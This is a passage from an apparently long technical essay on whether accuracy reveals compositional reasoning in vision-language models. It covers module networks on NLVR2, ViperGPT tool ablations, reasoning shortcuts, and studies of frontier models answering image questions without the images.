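| Chen and colleagues trained on the unbalanced questions first | GQA | 58.4% → 60.4% |

VQA is another benchmark of questions about photographs. Every change in the table shifted accuracy by at least two points, four times the gap between LXMERT and the Meta Module Network. Programs had an especially large effect. The network of Hu and colleagues scored 69.0% without layouts to imitate, about the same as the best monolithic network they tested. Most of its original lead therefore depended on supervision that the monolithic networks didn't get.

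Unlike monolithic networks, modular networks can also fail by running the wrong program. Chen and colleagues found that a standard program generator produced programs with the right result 93% of the time. Their own generator, which outlines the program before filling in the details, raised this to 98.8%. A module network with the standard generator could therefore lose several points of accuracy even if all its modules worked perfectly.

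Wrong programs can also lead to right answers. Johnson and colleagues reported that their network reached 88.6% accuracy on the answers after training on 9,000 programs, but Yi and colleagues found that it recovered only about half of the programs correctly after training on that many. They describe cases where the network produced a long, incorrect program that still gave the correct answer. Answer accuracy therefore doesn't establish that a modular network chose the right steps, let alone that its modules carried them out.

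The networks also differ in size. The Meta Module Network has roughly as many weights as a one-layer version of MCAN, but without targets for the intermediate steps it scored 58.1%, against 57.4% for a six-layer version. This slightly favours its design. Adding those targets raised its score by 2.3 points, more than three times the 0.7-point gap between the two networks.

CLEVR scores are also too close to the maximum to show much. The difference between 99.7% and 99.8% is one question in a thousand. The differences were larger when Hudson and Manning trained several networks on a tenth of the CLEVR questions. MAC scored 85.5%, while the other leading networks scored between 49.0% and 54.9%. The lower-scoring networks included both FiLM and the module network of Johnson and colleagues, so the gap didn't separate monolithic from modular designs.

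Mao and colleagues' system and MAC both score 98.9% on CLEVR. On easier questions, such as "How many red objects are there?", their system scored 98.7%, more than two points above MAC. This gap doesn't isolate the effect of the design, because Mao and colleagues started their system's training on short questions about simple scenes, which may have prepared it for this kind of test.

The system of Yi and colleagues shows how much a score can depend on vision alone. It reasons in explicit steps, written as Python code. When Chen and colleagues tried to reproduce the approach on GQA, it scored only about 30%. You could get about the same score without looking at the photographs, by giving the most common answer for each type of question. They attribute the low score to the difficulty of producing accurate scene graphs from real photographs. If you judged structure by accuracy, you'd conclude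 that the system reasons compositionally about CLEVR but not about GQA, even though the approach is the same.

Isolating the effect of architecture would require a monolithic and a modular network with the same image features, pre-training and supervision, and a similar number of weights. The questions would also have to be hard enough to keep both networks' accuracy well below 100%.

### When a language model writes the program

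More recent modular systems avoid much of this training by using a language model to write the program. ViperGPT (2023) gives the language model Codex a question and a list of tools, and Codex writes a short Python program that calls them. For "How many black cats are in the image?", the program calls an object detector to find the cats, uses a model that compares text with images to check whether each one is black, and returns the count.

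One of ViperGPT's tools is BLIP-2, a monolithic vision-language model that can answer questions about pictures on its own. ViperGPT scored higher than BLIP-2, which may have been because it breaks questions into steps or because its creators chose a different set of tools for each benchmark. In *Analyzing Modular Approaches for Visual Question Decomposition*, Khandelwal, Pavlick and Sun (2023) tried to separate these two explanations by giving ViperGPT the full set of tools on every benchmark.

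On GQA, ViperGPT's lead over BLIP-2 shrank from 6.2 points to 2.1. On OK-VQA, whose questions need outside knowledge, ViperGPT went from 11.1 points ahead to 3.6 behind. Averaged over the two benchmarks, it went from 8.7 points ahead to 0.8 behind. Khandelwal and colleagues conclude that the original gain came from choosing tools to suit each task.

The size of this effect is uncertain. Khandelwal and colleagues had to use published scores for the original task-specific versions because the prompts needed to rerun them weren't available. Their own run of BLIP-2 also scored lower than its creators had reported. Against the creators' figures, ViperGPT's original lead would average 4.7 points instead of 8.7, and the full-tool version would still be behind on both benchmarks.

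They then removed BLIP-2 from the tools in one version and every tool except BLIP-2 in another. The table gives accuracy in percent. For the first four rows, a language model judged whether each answer was correct, so "riding a horse" could count as a match for "horseback riding". The last column gives the higher accuracy from two versions of the prompt.

| Benchmark | BLIP-2 alone | ViperGPT, all tools | ViperGPT without BLIP-2 | ViperGPT with only BLIP-2 |
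|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | 64.8 | 63.9 | 55.0 | 64.4 |
| GQA | 51.1 | 52.6 | 46.9 | 47.8 |
| OK-VQA | 59.5 | 57.1 | 49.6 | 53.8 |
| A-OKVQA | 63.5 | 61.7 | 44.9 | 57.8 |
| A-OKVQA, multiple choice | 26.2 | 52.9 | 43.1 | 58.9 |
| ScienceQA, multiple choice | 37.0 | 36.0 | 33.2 | 47.7 |

On the four benchmarks with free-form answers, ViperGPT with only BLIP-2 kept 95% of the full system's accuracy on average, so most of that accuracy came from BLIP-2. Without BLIP-2, ViperGPT still kept 84%, which Khandelwal and colleagues take as a sign that its other tools can compensate. The 84% figure depends heavily on the scoring, though. Under the benchmarks' usual rules, which are based on matching words, removing BLIP-2 lowered ViperGPT's score on OK-VQA from 37.2% to 7.7%.

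The last column comes closest to measuring the effect of decomposition, because it compares BLIP-2 alone with programs that can call only BLIP-2. The programs scored lower on all four free-answer benchmarks and much higher on both multiple-choice ones, but neither result isolates that effect. Khandelwal and colleagues note that many of the programs passed the question to BLIP-2 in a single step, without decomposing it. On multiple-choice questions, ViperGPT also used a language model to match its answer to the nearest option, while BLIP-2 had to pick the option it assigned the highest probability. This difference could account for some of the 32.7-point gain on A-OKVQA.

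Khandelwal and colleagues also tried decomposing questions without programs. A language model asked BLIP-2 a series of follow-up questions in plain English, then answered the original question itself. On GQA this scored 47.7%, against 47.8% for programs that used only BLIP-2, and on ScienceQA it scored 64.6% against 47.7%. Across the free-answer benchmarks, it reached 92% of the programs' accuracy. So most of the programs' accuracy didn't depend on writing the steps as code. Using code also caused failures, since about a fifth of ViperGPT's programs for ScienceQA didn't run to the end.

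The language models in these experiments date from 2022, and current ones are far better at writing code. Current vision models are also better at answering questions without help, so it's hard to guess whether decomposition would now add more or less. The same uncertainty applies to any assistant that crops a picture or runs code before it answers. Measuring what the tools contribute would require testing the same model with and without them, and keeping the choice of tools fixed across tasks.

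Unlike LXMERT or MDETR, systems like these produce a program you can read to see which tools were called. If the program found the cats, checked their colour and counted them, the system as a whole worked in steps, regardless of what happened inside each tool. If the program sent the whole question to BLIP-2, the reasoning took place inside a monolithic network, and the program doesn't show how.

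## Modular networks whose modules do not do their assigned jobs

Finding out what the modules in a program did requires comparing each module's output with what it should have returned. Subramanian and colleagues did this on NLVR2. Their most accurate module network came within half a point of LXMERT's accuracy, yet its modules mostly picked out the wrong objects.

### How to score a module's output

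The comparison needs a correct program for every sentence. Crowdworkers had already broken many NLVR2 sentences into steps for another dataset, and Subramanian and colleagues automatically converted these steps into programs for 26,311 training examples and 5,772 held-out development examples. For 536 of the development examples, experts then drew boxes around the objects that each of four modules should return: `find`, `filter`, `with-relation` (which keeps objects that stand in some relation to another object) and `relocate` (which moves from one object to a related one, such as from a dog to its tongue).

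The modules can only choose among boxes from the object detector, and these rarely line up exactly with boxes drawn by hand, so two boxes count as a match if the area they share is more than half of the total area they cover. A 10 × 10 box shifted sideways by 3 units still matches the original, because the two share 70 of the 130 square units they cover, or 54%. With a shift of 4 units, they share 60 of 140, or 43%, and no longer match.

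A module selects a box if it gives it a probability above 0.5. Precision is the share of selected boxes that match a hand-drawn box, and recall is the share of hand-drawn boxes that match a selected one. Suppose a picture has three dogs and `find[dogs]` selects four boxes: two around the same dog, one around another dog and one around a chair. Three of the four selected boxes are right, so precision is 0.75. The module found two of the three dogs, so recall is 0.67. The F1 score combines the two:

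F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here it is 0.71. F1 is low if either precision or recall is low, so a module can't score well by selecting every box or only one safe box.

Subramanian and colleagues use the average F1 over the 536 examples as their main measure of module-wise faithfulness, which is how closely each module's output matches what its assigned operation should return. Even a perfect module would score only 0.89, because the detector sometimes fails to draw a suitable box.

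### Nearly equal accuracy, very different modules

The six tested versions of the module network differ in the design of the `count` module and in their use of two changes to how the network handles words and how it learns.

| Network | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LXMERT | 71.7% | – | – | – |
| Modules, flexible counter | 71.2% | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.11 |
| Modules, adding counter | 68.4% | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
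| Modules, overlap-aware counter | 69.6% | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| … with isolated words | 67.3% | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| … with pre-trained modules | 69.6% | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| … with both | 68.7% | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Best possible with the detector's boxes | – | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.89 |

The most accurate module network was also the least faithful. Its precision and recall were both 0.39 but its F1 was only 0.11, which is possible because all three figures are averages over examples. If a network had precision 0.72 and recall 0.06 on one example and the reverse on another, precision and recall would both average 0.39, but F1 would be 0.11 on each example. So the modules may often have selected far too few boxes or far too many. When Subramanian and colleagues pooled the boxes from all examples, only 7% of the boxes this network's modules selected were correct.

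How much should we make of the half-point gap between this network and LXMERT? The accuracies probably cover all 5,772 development examples with programs, since LXMERT was "trained and evaluated on the same subset of data", although the paper doesn't state the number beside the scores. On that assumption, the standard error of LXMERT's accuracy is:

√(0.717 × 0.283 / 5,772) ≈ 0.0059

This means the score would typically vary by about 0.6 points from one random sample of this size to another. If the two networks had answered separate samples, the standard error of the gap between them would be about 0.8 points, which is larger than the gap itself. They answered the same questions, which usually makes the comparison more precise, but the gap could still easily be due to chance. It would exceed two standard errors only if one network was right and the other wrong on fewer than about 4% of the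 examples.

The most faithful version scores three points below LXMERT. That is about 3.5 standard errors if we treat the samples as independent, so the difference is probably real. The difference in faithfulness between this version and the flexible-counter network is also too large to be explained by chance. Subramanian and colleagues swapped the two networks' F1 scores at random on about half of the examples and repeated this 100,000 times. Fewer than one in a thousand of these shuffles produced a gap as large as the real one.

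The F1 values depend on the scoring rule. Many selected boxes overlap the right object but just miss the 50% threshold. When Subramanian and colleagues stopped counting these against precision, the least faithful network's F1 rose from 0.11 to 0.25 and the most faithful network's from 0.47 to 0.62. Pooling all the examples gives 0.11 and 0.38, and averaging over each use of a module gives 0.39 and 0.55. The flexible counter has the lowest F1 under every rule, but the gap varies a lot.

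A low score can mean either that the module is doing some other job or that it is doing its own job badly. In the most faithful network, `find[dogs]` averages 0.71, while `find` scores only 0.05 for safety pins and 0.22 for rolls of toilet paper. The network may have seen too few safety pins to recognise them, which seems more likely than `find` having taken on a different role for them. Objects such as water and grass are hard to draw a box around, which lowers the score of any module that looks for them.

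### Why training on answers permits this

In this network, `filter` multiplies the probability it receives for each box by its own factor and passes only the product to `count`. The made-up numbers below show two ways to divide the work between `find` and `filter` for the sentence "there is one black dog" and the same three boxes as before.

| Box | `find`, as intended | `filter` factor | Product | `find`, black dogs only | `filter` factor | Product |
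|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black dog | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| White dog | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| Chair | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |

In the second version, `find` has already discarded the white dog and `filter` does almost nothing. Both versions produce the same product, and therefore the same answer and loss, so training does not favor the intended version.

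Sharing the `find` weights between programs may not prevent this, because `find` receives LXMERT's vector for a word, which already contains information from the rest of the sentence. The vector for "car" in "red car" can encode "red", so `find[car]` may return only the red cars. In "there are two cars", the vector is different, so the same weights can return all the cars.

Subramanian and colleagues show a likely case of this. For a sentence about llamas eating, `find[llamas]` selected none of the llamas in a picture where they weren't eating. In another example, a network correctly judged "all the dogs are black" to be false even though `find[dogs]` had missed one of the dogs. They attribute this to `find` doing `filter`'s job as well as its own.

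The design of `count` matters for a similar reason. The flexible counter weights each box's appearance vector by the probability from the earlier modules, adds up the weighted vectors and passes the sum through a small network that outputs a number. Because the vectors carry information about what the boxes look like, the counter can do some of the finding and filtering itself. LXMERT could even have computed the number already and stored it in every box's vector, and `count` could then read it almost regardless of which boxes `find` had chosen. In one example from Subramanian and colleagues, `find` gave meaningless probabilities to most of the boxes, but `count` still returned the correct answer, three.

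This kind of failure can occur without a flexible module at the end. Researchers who combine neural networks with symbolic rules call it a reasoning shortcut, and *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (2025) gives a simple example. A network labels two handwritten digits, and a fixed rule adds the labels and reports whether the sum is odd or even. The network could label a 7 as "7" and a 4 as "4", which gives 11, an odd number. It could also label every odd digit "1" and every even digit "0", which gives 1, also odd. Both labelings give the right answer for every pair of digits, so more examples of this task would not separate them. Separating them requires a different task, such as reporting the sum.

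In the digits example, the reasoning step is correct, but the symbols it works on don't mean what their names suggest. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) makes the same point about systems with named concepts such as "pedestrian" and "red light", which can perform almost optimally on a task while the names stand for something else.

These results are evidence against inferring faithful modules from accuracy, but they don't rule out structural compositionality. Even if `find` returns only black dogs, one part of LXMERT may still find dogs while another checks colours. The scores show that the modules don't separate these steps as their labels indicate. Determining whether the steps are separated elsewhere would require examining LXMERT's internals.

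### Three remedies and what they cost

Subramanian and colleagues tried to make it harder for one module to do another's work. They first used a counter that only sums the probabilities from the earlier modules, with no weights and no access to the pictures. If the sum is too low, training can only fix it by changing those probabilities. But this counter also makes mistakes. It counts two boxes around one dog as two dogs, and it counts twenty boxes with a probability of 5% each as one object that isn't there. Using it raised F1 from 0.11 to 0.28 and lowered accuracy by 2.8 points.

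The overlap-aware counter also ignores appearance, but it learns to merge overlapping boxes and disregard unlikely ones. It has fewer than 300 adjustable weights, so it has little capacity to take over other jobs. It matched the adding counter's F1 of 0.28 and recovered 1.2 points of accuracy.

They then isolated the words. When `find[car]` runs, the network blanks out the rest of the sentence before LXMERT processes it, so the vector for "car" can't include information from "red". With the overlap-aware counter, this raised F1 by 0.05 and lowered accuracy by 2.3 points. The drop in accuracy isn't surprising, because context often helps a network interpret a word.

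The remaining remedy gives `find` and `filter` direct feedback. Before training on NLVR2, Subramanian and colleagues trained these modules on GQA questions such as "Are there any red cars?", where annotations show which objects are cars and which of those are red. Detector boxes that closely matched a correct object served as positive examples and boxes with little overlap as negative ones. For a box with probability p, the extra loss is:

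−log p if the box is right, and −log(1 − p) if it is wrong

With natural logarithms, the penalty for a box around a car is 2.3 if `find[car]` gives the box a probability of 0.1, but only 0.1 if the probability is 0.9. This penalty applies even if the final answer is correct. Pre-training raised F1 by 0.08 without reducing accuracy.

Together, isolating the words and pre-training raised F1 by 0.19, more than the sum of their separate effects, but lowered accuracy by 0.9 points. `find` improved most, from 0.12 with the flexible counter to 0.52 in the final version. `relocate` fell from 0.27 to 0.21, perhaps because it got no pre-training and often has to pick out very small objects.

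Subramanian and colleagues call the 2.5-point drop in accuracy minimal, but it is five times the gap between the flexible-counter network and LXMERT. Whether the drop matters depends on what the network is for. Even the most faithful version reaches only about half of the best possible F1, so its program is not a reliable account of how it gets an answer.

The pattern was similar on DROP, a benchmark of questions about passages of text, where modules select words and numbers instead of boxes. One version of the text network included a module that could skip all the steps and extract an answer directly from the passage. Removing it made the other modules more faithful but lowered the network's score on the answers from 63.5 to 60.8. In a different version, which learned from correct programs, supervising some module outputs made the modules more faithful and slightly raised the score, from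 65.3 to 65.7.

### Whether faithful modules generalize better

If modules do their assigned jobs, you'd expect them to keep working when a program connects them in a new way. Subramanian and colleagues tested this on NLVR2 by restricting the training programs in three ways:

- Training programs had at most 7 modules, and test programs had more.
- Training programs used `filter` at most once, and test programs used it at least twice.
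- Training programs never combined `filter` with `with-relation`, and test programs always did.

In a comparison of the flexible counter, the adding counter and the most faithful version, the more faithful networks didn't generalize better, and the least faithful one tended to do best.

The result on DROP was the opposite. The training questions involved maximums and greater-than comparisons, while the test questions involved minimums and less-than comparisons. The network scored 32.3 on the new questions without extra feedback on module outputs and 78.3 with it. It received correct programs in both cases, so better parsing can't explain the difference.

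The tests differ in how much accuracy drops when a module does the wrong job. Suppose `find[touchdown]` has learned to return only the longest touchdown in a passage. This works for questions about the longest touchdown but not for questions about the shortest, because the next module receives only the longest. The NLVR2 tests use longer programs or new combinations of modules, and a network whose modules do the wrong jobs could still do well on them if LXMERT has already computed much of the answer from the full sentence.

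Faithful modules may also be at a disadvantage on long programs if they aren't very accurate. A network that depends on its modules can fail whenever one of them does. If each module were right 80% of the time and every mistake mattered, a program with 7 modules would succeed 21% of the time and one with 10 modules 11% of the time. A network that bypasses its modules avoids this problem. Neither explanation has direct evidence, and the networks on the two benchmarks differ in too many ways for a clean comparison.

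### When separate modules specialize

When a task uses photographs and English sentences, it is hard to tell why a module failed to specialize. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, used artificial tasks for which they knew how the modules should divide the work. In the simplest one, a network receives two numbers and a label for a rule, and each rule is a different weighted sum of the numbers. If the network has as many modules as there are rules, it should ideally use one module for each rule.

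"Is a Modular Architecture Enough?" compares a monolithic network with three modular ones. Each input contains two numbers and a label for the rule to apply to them. In the standard modular network, every module proposes an answer and a confidence, and the output is the average of the answers weighted by confidence. In the second, the confidences depend only on the rule label, so the two numbers can't affect how the modules are weighted. In the third, the researchers assigned one module to each rule themselves.

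Across about 20,000 trained networks, those with assigned modules usually performed best, especially when there were many rules. The standard modular networks beat the monolithic ones only by a small margin and didn't learn the ideal assignment. Some of their modules went almost unused while others covered several rules, and this got worse as the number of rules rose from 2 to 32. Weights for a perfect division existed, but training didn't find them, and too little data can't be the reason because the networks received new examples at every step.

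The module networks on NLVR2 resemble the version with assigned modules in that the program decides which module runs. But in the simplest task of Mittal and colleagues, the chosen module's output is the final answer, so training corrects it directly. On NLVR2, feedback reaches `find` only through the modules that come after it, which can compensate for its mistakes.

Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *On The Specialization of Neural Modules*, studied the same problem mathematically, in networks simple enough to calculate the whole course of training. In one task, eight objects each have a unique position and one of two sizes, two shapes and two colours. A network can learn what to do from the three properties, which would carry over to new objects, or it can memorise an answer for each position. Networks without modules never relied on the properties alone, although they had the capacity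 to. Modular networks did, but only when the modules kept the properties completely separate from the positions. Modules that receive LXMERT's mixed vectors have nothing close to that separation.

Even strict limits on communication between modules may not be enough to make them do their assigned jobs. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, built networks with two modules of 25 neurons, each of which saw one handwritten digit. The network had to name one of the digits if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit otherwise. Each module could recognise its own digit and send the other module only a single bit, indicating whether that digit was odd or even.

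They measured how separate the modules were with a standard score, Q, which depends on the share p of possible connections between the modules that actually exist:

Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p))

Q measures modularity. It is 0 if every neuron connects to every other and 0.5 if the modules have no connections between them. At Q = 0.4, which counts as very modular, the fraction p of possible connections between modules that are present is about 0.11, or about 69 of 625 in each direction. The modules specialized only weakly at that level, and specialization rose sharply only as Q approached its maximum. Béna and Goodman found the same pattern when they tested what they could infer about the digits from each module's activity, when they disabled one module, and when they compared activity while holding one digit fixed.

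Specialization was stronger when the two digits were unrelated, when each module had its own input, and when neurons or connections were scarce. It also changed while the network processed a single input. A module could start out specialized in its own digit and lose that specialization as soon as the other module began sending it information. Even in a network that does specialize, a label such as "the `find` module" may therefore be too simple, because what a module does can depend on when you measure it.

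On this basis, you'd expect weak specialization in the NLVR2 networks, because their modules all draw on the same LXMERT vectors and LXMERT has far more capacity than 25 neurons. But this extrapolates from toy networks with only two modules, and Béna and Goodman point out that some forms of specialization that appear in larger networks might not show up in such a simple setup.

### The case for modules anyway

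These results still leave a good argument for modular design. Subramanian and colleagues could discover that `find` wasn't finding dogs because a person can check that module's output. They couldn't give LXMERT a faithfulness score because it has no such output to compare with the hand-drawn boxes. Researchers can also train a module's output directly, as the pre-training on GQA shows, but this requires annotations of the correct intermediate results.

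The same argument applies to recent vision-language models that crop or edit a picture before they answer. *CodeV* (Hou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested two such open-source models, DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, on questions about small objects in large photographs. For each correct answer, GPT-4o judged whether any of the model's crops contained the object in question. At least one crop did for only 57% of DeepEyes's correct answers and 43% of Pixel-Reasoner's. In the rest, the model answered correctly after cropping the wrong part of the picture.

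Hou and colleagues blame the training reward, which depended mainly on the final answer and on whether the model used a tool at all. They trained their own model, CodeV, with a reward that has a separate term for the crops:

reward = λ₁ × (quality of the answer) + λ₂ × (average usefulness of the tool outputs)

The λs set the weight of each term. A judge model scores usefulness using only the question and the tool output, not the model's written reasoning. CodeV's crops contained the right object much more often, with no loss of accuracy. *FaithEyes* (2026) reports a similar improvement from rewarding useful crops and giving the model feedback on each crop's usefulness as it works.

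Some of this improvement was almost guaranteed, because Hou and colleagues rewarded crops that show the right object and then measured how often crops did so. Even when a crop shows the right object, the model may not have used it, since it still has the original picture. You could test this by replacing the crop with one of a different object and checking whether the answer changes.

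## How accuracy can overstate or understate what a model does

Inferring structure from accuracy assumes that a model with the right answer got it by the intended steps. Researchers have tested this by taking away something those steps need, such as the picture, and by asking the model to state the rule it used. They found that accuracy can overstate what a model does, because some models answer correctly without the intended steps. It can also understate what a model does, because some models state the right rule but fail to carry it out, or lose points because of how a benchmark combines its scores.

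### Answers that the text gives away

Datasets of questions about photographs have had this problem from the start. *Roses are Red, Violets are Blue... But Should VQA expect Them To?* (Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues, 2020) recounts that the first large one, VQA from 2015, had very uneven answers, which led to a revised version. A later dataset, VQA-CP, gave the test questions different answer frequencies from the training questions, so that a network relying on the training frequencies would do badly. Some researchers then built methods around this known difference. Others raised scores on VQA-CP by training networks to look at the parts of a picture that people considered relevant, but using random parts worked at least as well.

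Kervadec and colleagues made a benchmark called GQA-OOD that leaves GQA's training data alone and scores common and rare answers separately. They start from GQA's groups of similar questions, such as those about the colour of roses, and measure how even the answers in each group are:

evenness = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p_d log p_d) / log d

Here d is the number of possible answers and each p is the share of questions with that answer. The result is 1 if all answers are equally common and 0 if only one answer occurs. Groups that score below 0.9 are kept. Within a group, an answer counts as rare if it occurs at most 1.2 times as often as the average answer.

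Suppose that 100 questions about roses have the answers red (70), white (20), yellow (7) and blue (3). The evenness is 0.62, so the group stays in. Each answer occurs 25 times on average, so the limit is 30 and every colour except red is rare. A network that always outputs "red" scores 70% on the whole group and 0% on the questions with rare answers.

To check their measure, Kervadec and colleagues trained one network on GQA's balanced questions and a copy on all the questions, where the answers are more uneven and easier to exploit. Overall accuracy was 60.7% for the first and 59.8% for the second. On questions with rare answers, using a stricter limit of 0.5 times the average frequency, accuracy was 33.8% and 29.5%. The gap was 4.3 percentage points on these questions but 0.9 overall, so overall accuracy hid most of the difference.

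In one study, the tested models, which included LXMERT and the Meta Module Network, struggled with rare answers. None of the study's bias-reduction methods improved accuracy on those answers, according to *Visual Question Answering* (2023), a survey of the field. Low accuracy on rare answers is still ambiguous, because a network might correctly identify colour as the property to check but have had too few examples of blue roses to recognise one.

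Captions can also reveal the correct answer. *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (2022) introduced ARO, a test of whether models are sensitive to word order. Given a picture, a model must choose between a correct caption and a rearranged one. Several models did no better than chance, as you'd expect if they recognised the words but ignored their order.

Many of the wrong captions in benchmarks such as ARO look wrong even without the picture. One says that the grass is eating the horse. *SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested two text-only models on ARO and two similar benchmarks. One model rates how plausible a sentence is, the other rates its grammar, and each picks the caption it rates higher. On 9 of the 10 tasks, a text-only model matched or beat the best of 17 versions of CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits a picture.

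This makes improvements on such benchmarks hard to interpret. Scores had risen when researchers trained models on rearranged captions, but the models could have learned to spot odd sentences rather than to match words to objects.

SugarCrepe is a 7,512-item replacement for older benchmarks. Hsieh and colleagues asked ChatGPT for wrong captions that were fluent and sensible, then checked by hand that each was false of its picture. They also balanced the ratings that two text-only models gave the captions for plausibility and grammar. For each item, they subtracted the wrong caption's ratings from the right caption's. If 40 items had gaps of about +0.3 and +0.2, and only 10 had gaps of about −0.3 and −0.2, they kept 10 of each. After this, a higher rating no longer indicates the right caption. Training on rearranged captions helped much less on SugarCrepe than on the older benchmarks. The balancing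 only covers cues that these two models can detect, so another text-only model might still use other cues to pick the right caption.

### Frontier models without the picture

The same problem affects much newer models. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested four models from 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5) on three general benchmarks and three medical or biological ones, with and without the pictures or videos. Without the images, and without any warning that they were missing, the models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy on average. They often described the missing image in detail, which is why Asadi and colleagues call this a mirage.

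For three of the benchmarks, Asadi and colleagues also report how many questions each of three models got right without images. The table converts these counts to percentages. The last column gives accuracy with images after removing every question that at least one of the three models got right without images.

| Benchmark | Model | With images | Without images | Share kept | With images, remaining questions |
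|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 63% | 67.1% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 73% | 68.2% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 55% | 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 41.1% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 75% | 39.1% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% | 52.3% |
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 71% | 15.4% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 71% | 22.1% |
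| | Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 47% | 23.2% |

These figures don't quite fit the claim by Asadi and colleagues that every model's accuracy without images exceeded the gain from adding them. Gemini 3 Pro scored 32.1% on MicroVQA without images, and adding them raised its score by 36.7 points. The counts may come from a different run.

The share of accuracy that a model keeps also includes lucky guesses. MMMU-Pro has four options per question, so random guessing gets 25%. Subtracting that from both of GPT-5.1's scores lowers the share it kept from 63% to 45%. This is still a lot, because MMMU-Pro had already filtered out questions that text-only models could solve.

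In at least some benchmarks, the text of the questions is enough to predict many of the answers. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays with the X-rays removed. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat the frontier models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. Without the images, it must have used medical statistics and patterns in how the benchmark's creators wrote the questions. Frontier models may also have seen some of the public test questions in training.

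To find questions that a model can answer without the picture, researchers often tell the model that the picture is missing and ask it to guess. GPT-5.1 did worse on all three benchmarks in the table with these instructions than when given only the question. A test that asks for guesses can therefore miss some of these questions.

Removing every question that a model got right without images left only about a quarter of each benchmark. Some of those correct answers were lucky guesses. If three models guessed independently on four-option questions, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.75³ ≈ 58% of them, even if the text contained no clues.

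GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on MicroVQA, where the options run from A to E and random guessing would get at least 20%. Every model had answered the remaining questions wrongly without the pictures, so a model that ignored the pictures and repeated its blind answers would score 0%. GPT-5.1's below-chance score suggests that it still chose some wrong answers because of the text, even after it got the pictures.

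A model that can answer questions without the pictures may still use the pictures when it has them, and Asadi and colleagues don't claim otherwise. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right without pictures and 80 with them. It might use the pictures only for the extra 20, or it might use them for all 100, with the picture and the text pointing to the same answer in the 60 it got right without pictures.

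Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, looked for a sign of this difference inside two open models. They labeled an answer given with the picture "mirage-like" if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the picture, and "non-mirage-like" if the model said it couldn't tell without the picture. They trained linear probes to predict the label from the model's activity while it had the picture. Across three benchmarks, the probes were right 72% of the time for one model and 61% for the other, where guessing would get 50%. Probes that compared the activity for two paraphrases of the same question, one with each label, reached 92% and 77%.

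The models' activity differs between the two kinds of answer. But a model that looked at the picture and found what it expected would also give the same answer both ways. Ben-Levi and colleagues describe their label as a proxy and leave tests of cause and effect to future work.

### Removing only the relevant part of the picture

In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026) kept the picture but removed or changed the evidence in it. Their main benchmark, POPE, consists of yes/no questions about whether an object, such as a baseball glove, is present. The intended procedure is short, since the model only has to look for the glove and then check whether it found one.

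The researchers first deleted image tokens, the vectors that represent patches of the picture, before these reached the language model. For two of the models, deleting a random 75% of them lowered accuracy on POPE by only about 3%. An earlier part of each model has already mixed information between patches, so the remaining vectors may still describe the deleted areas, which makes this result less surprising. But blacking out or adding noise to large parts of the picture itself gave similar results.

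The models' accuracy fell almost to chance on POPE and two other benchmarks when they were given no picture, so it depended on having a picture, unlike much of the accuracy that Asadi and colleagues measured. This result doesn't show whether the object itself had to be visible in the picture.

To find out, Lan and colleagues took questions whose correct answer was "yes" and removed the object in question from the image in three ways. They blacked out its exact outline, blacked out a box around it, or replaced it with an unrelated object. The table gives the share of "yes" answers, and its first three columns are from POPE.

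| Model | Original | Outline blacked out | Box blacked out | Object replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96% | 90% | 74% | 35% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99% | 94% | 84% | 34% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93% | 75% | 44% | 27% |
| InternVL3-8B | 97% | 80% | 57% | 37% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96% | 83% | 59% | 50% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97% | 87% | 71% | 63% |

A "yes" can be reasonable even after the outline has been blacked out, because a glove-shaped hole at the end of a baseball player's arm is good evidence of a glove. A person might say "yes" too. The box removes the silhouette, which may be why it had a larger effect. Replacing the object is the clearest test, because a different object is now where the glove was and the right answer is "no". The models still said "yes" 27% to 63% of the time, apparently because the rest of the scene suggested the original object.

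So some of the original correct answers may also have come from the scene. Accuracy can't show whether they did, because the glove and the baseball field usually appear together.

Lan and colleagues also measured how strongly each model preferred "yes":

margin = log p(yes) − log p(no)

If the margin falls from 4 to 1, the odds of "yes" drop from about 55:1 to about 3:1, but the answer stays the same, because accuracy changes only when the margin crosses zero. The margins did shrink when Lan and colleagues edited the object, so the models were using it to some extent.

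Pictures that contradict expectations are another way to separate an object from its usual setting. In *Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?*, Lin, Su and colleagues (2026) generated pictures of subjects such as a black banana or a boat in a bathroom and wrote 4,698 questions about them. The best closed model scored about 60%, while people scored 96%. Generated pictures might also be harder to read for other reasons, so to attribute the errors to expectations, you'd want to know how many of the wrong answers were the expected ones, such as "yellow" for the banana.

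### Right answers from unintended rules

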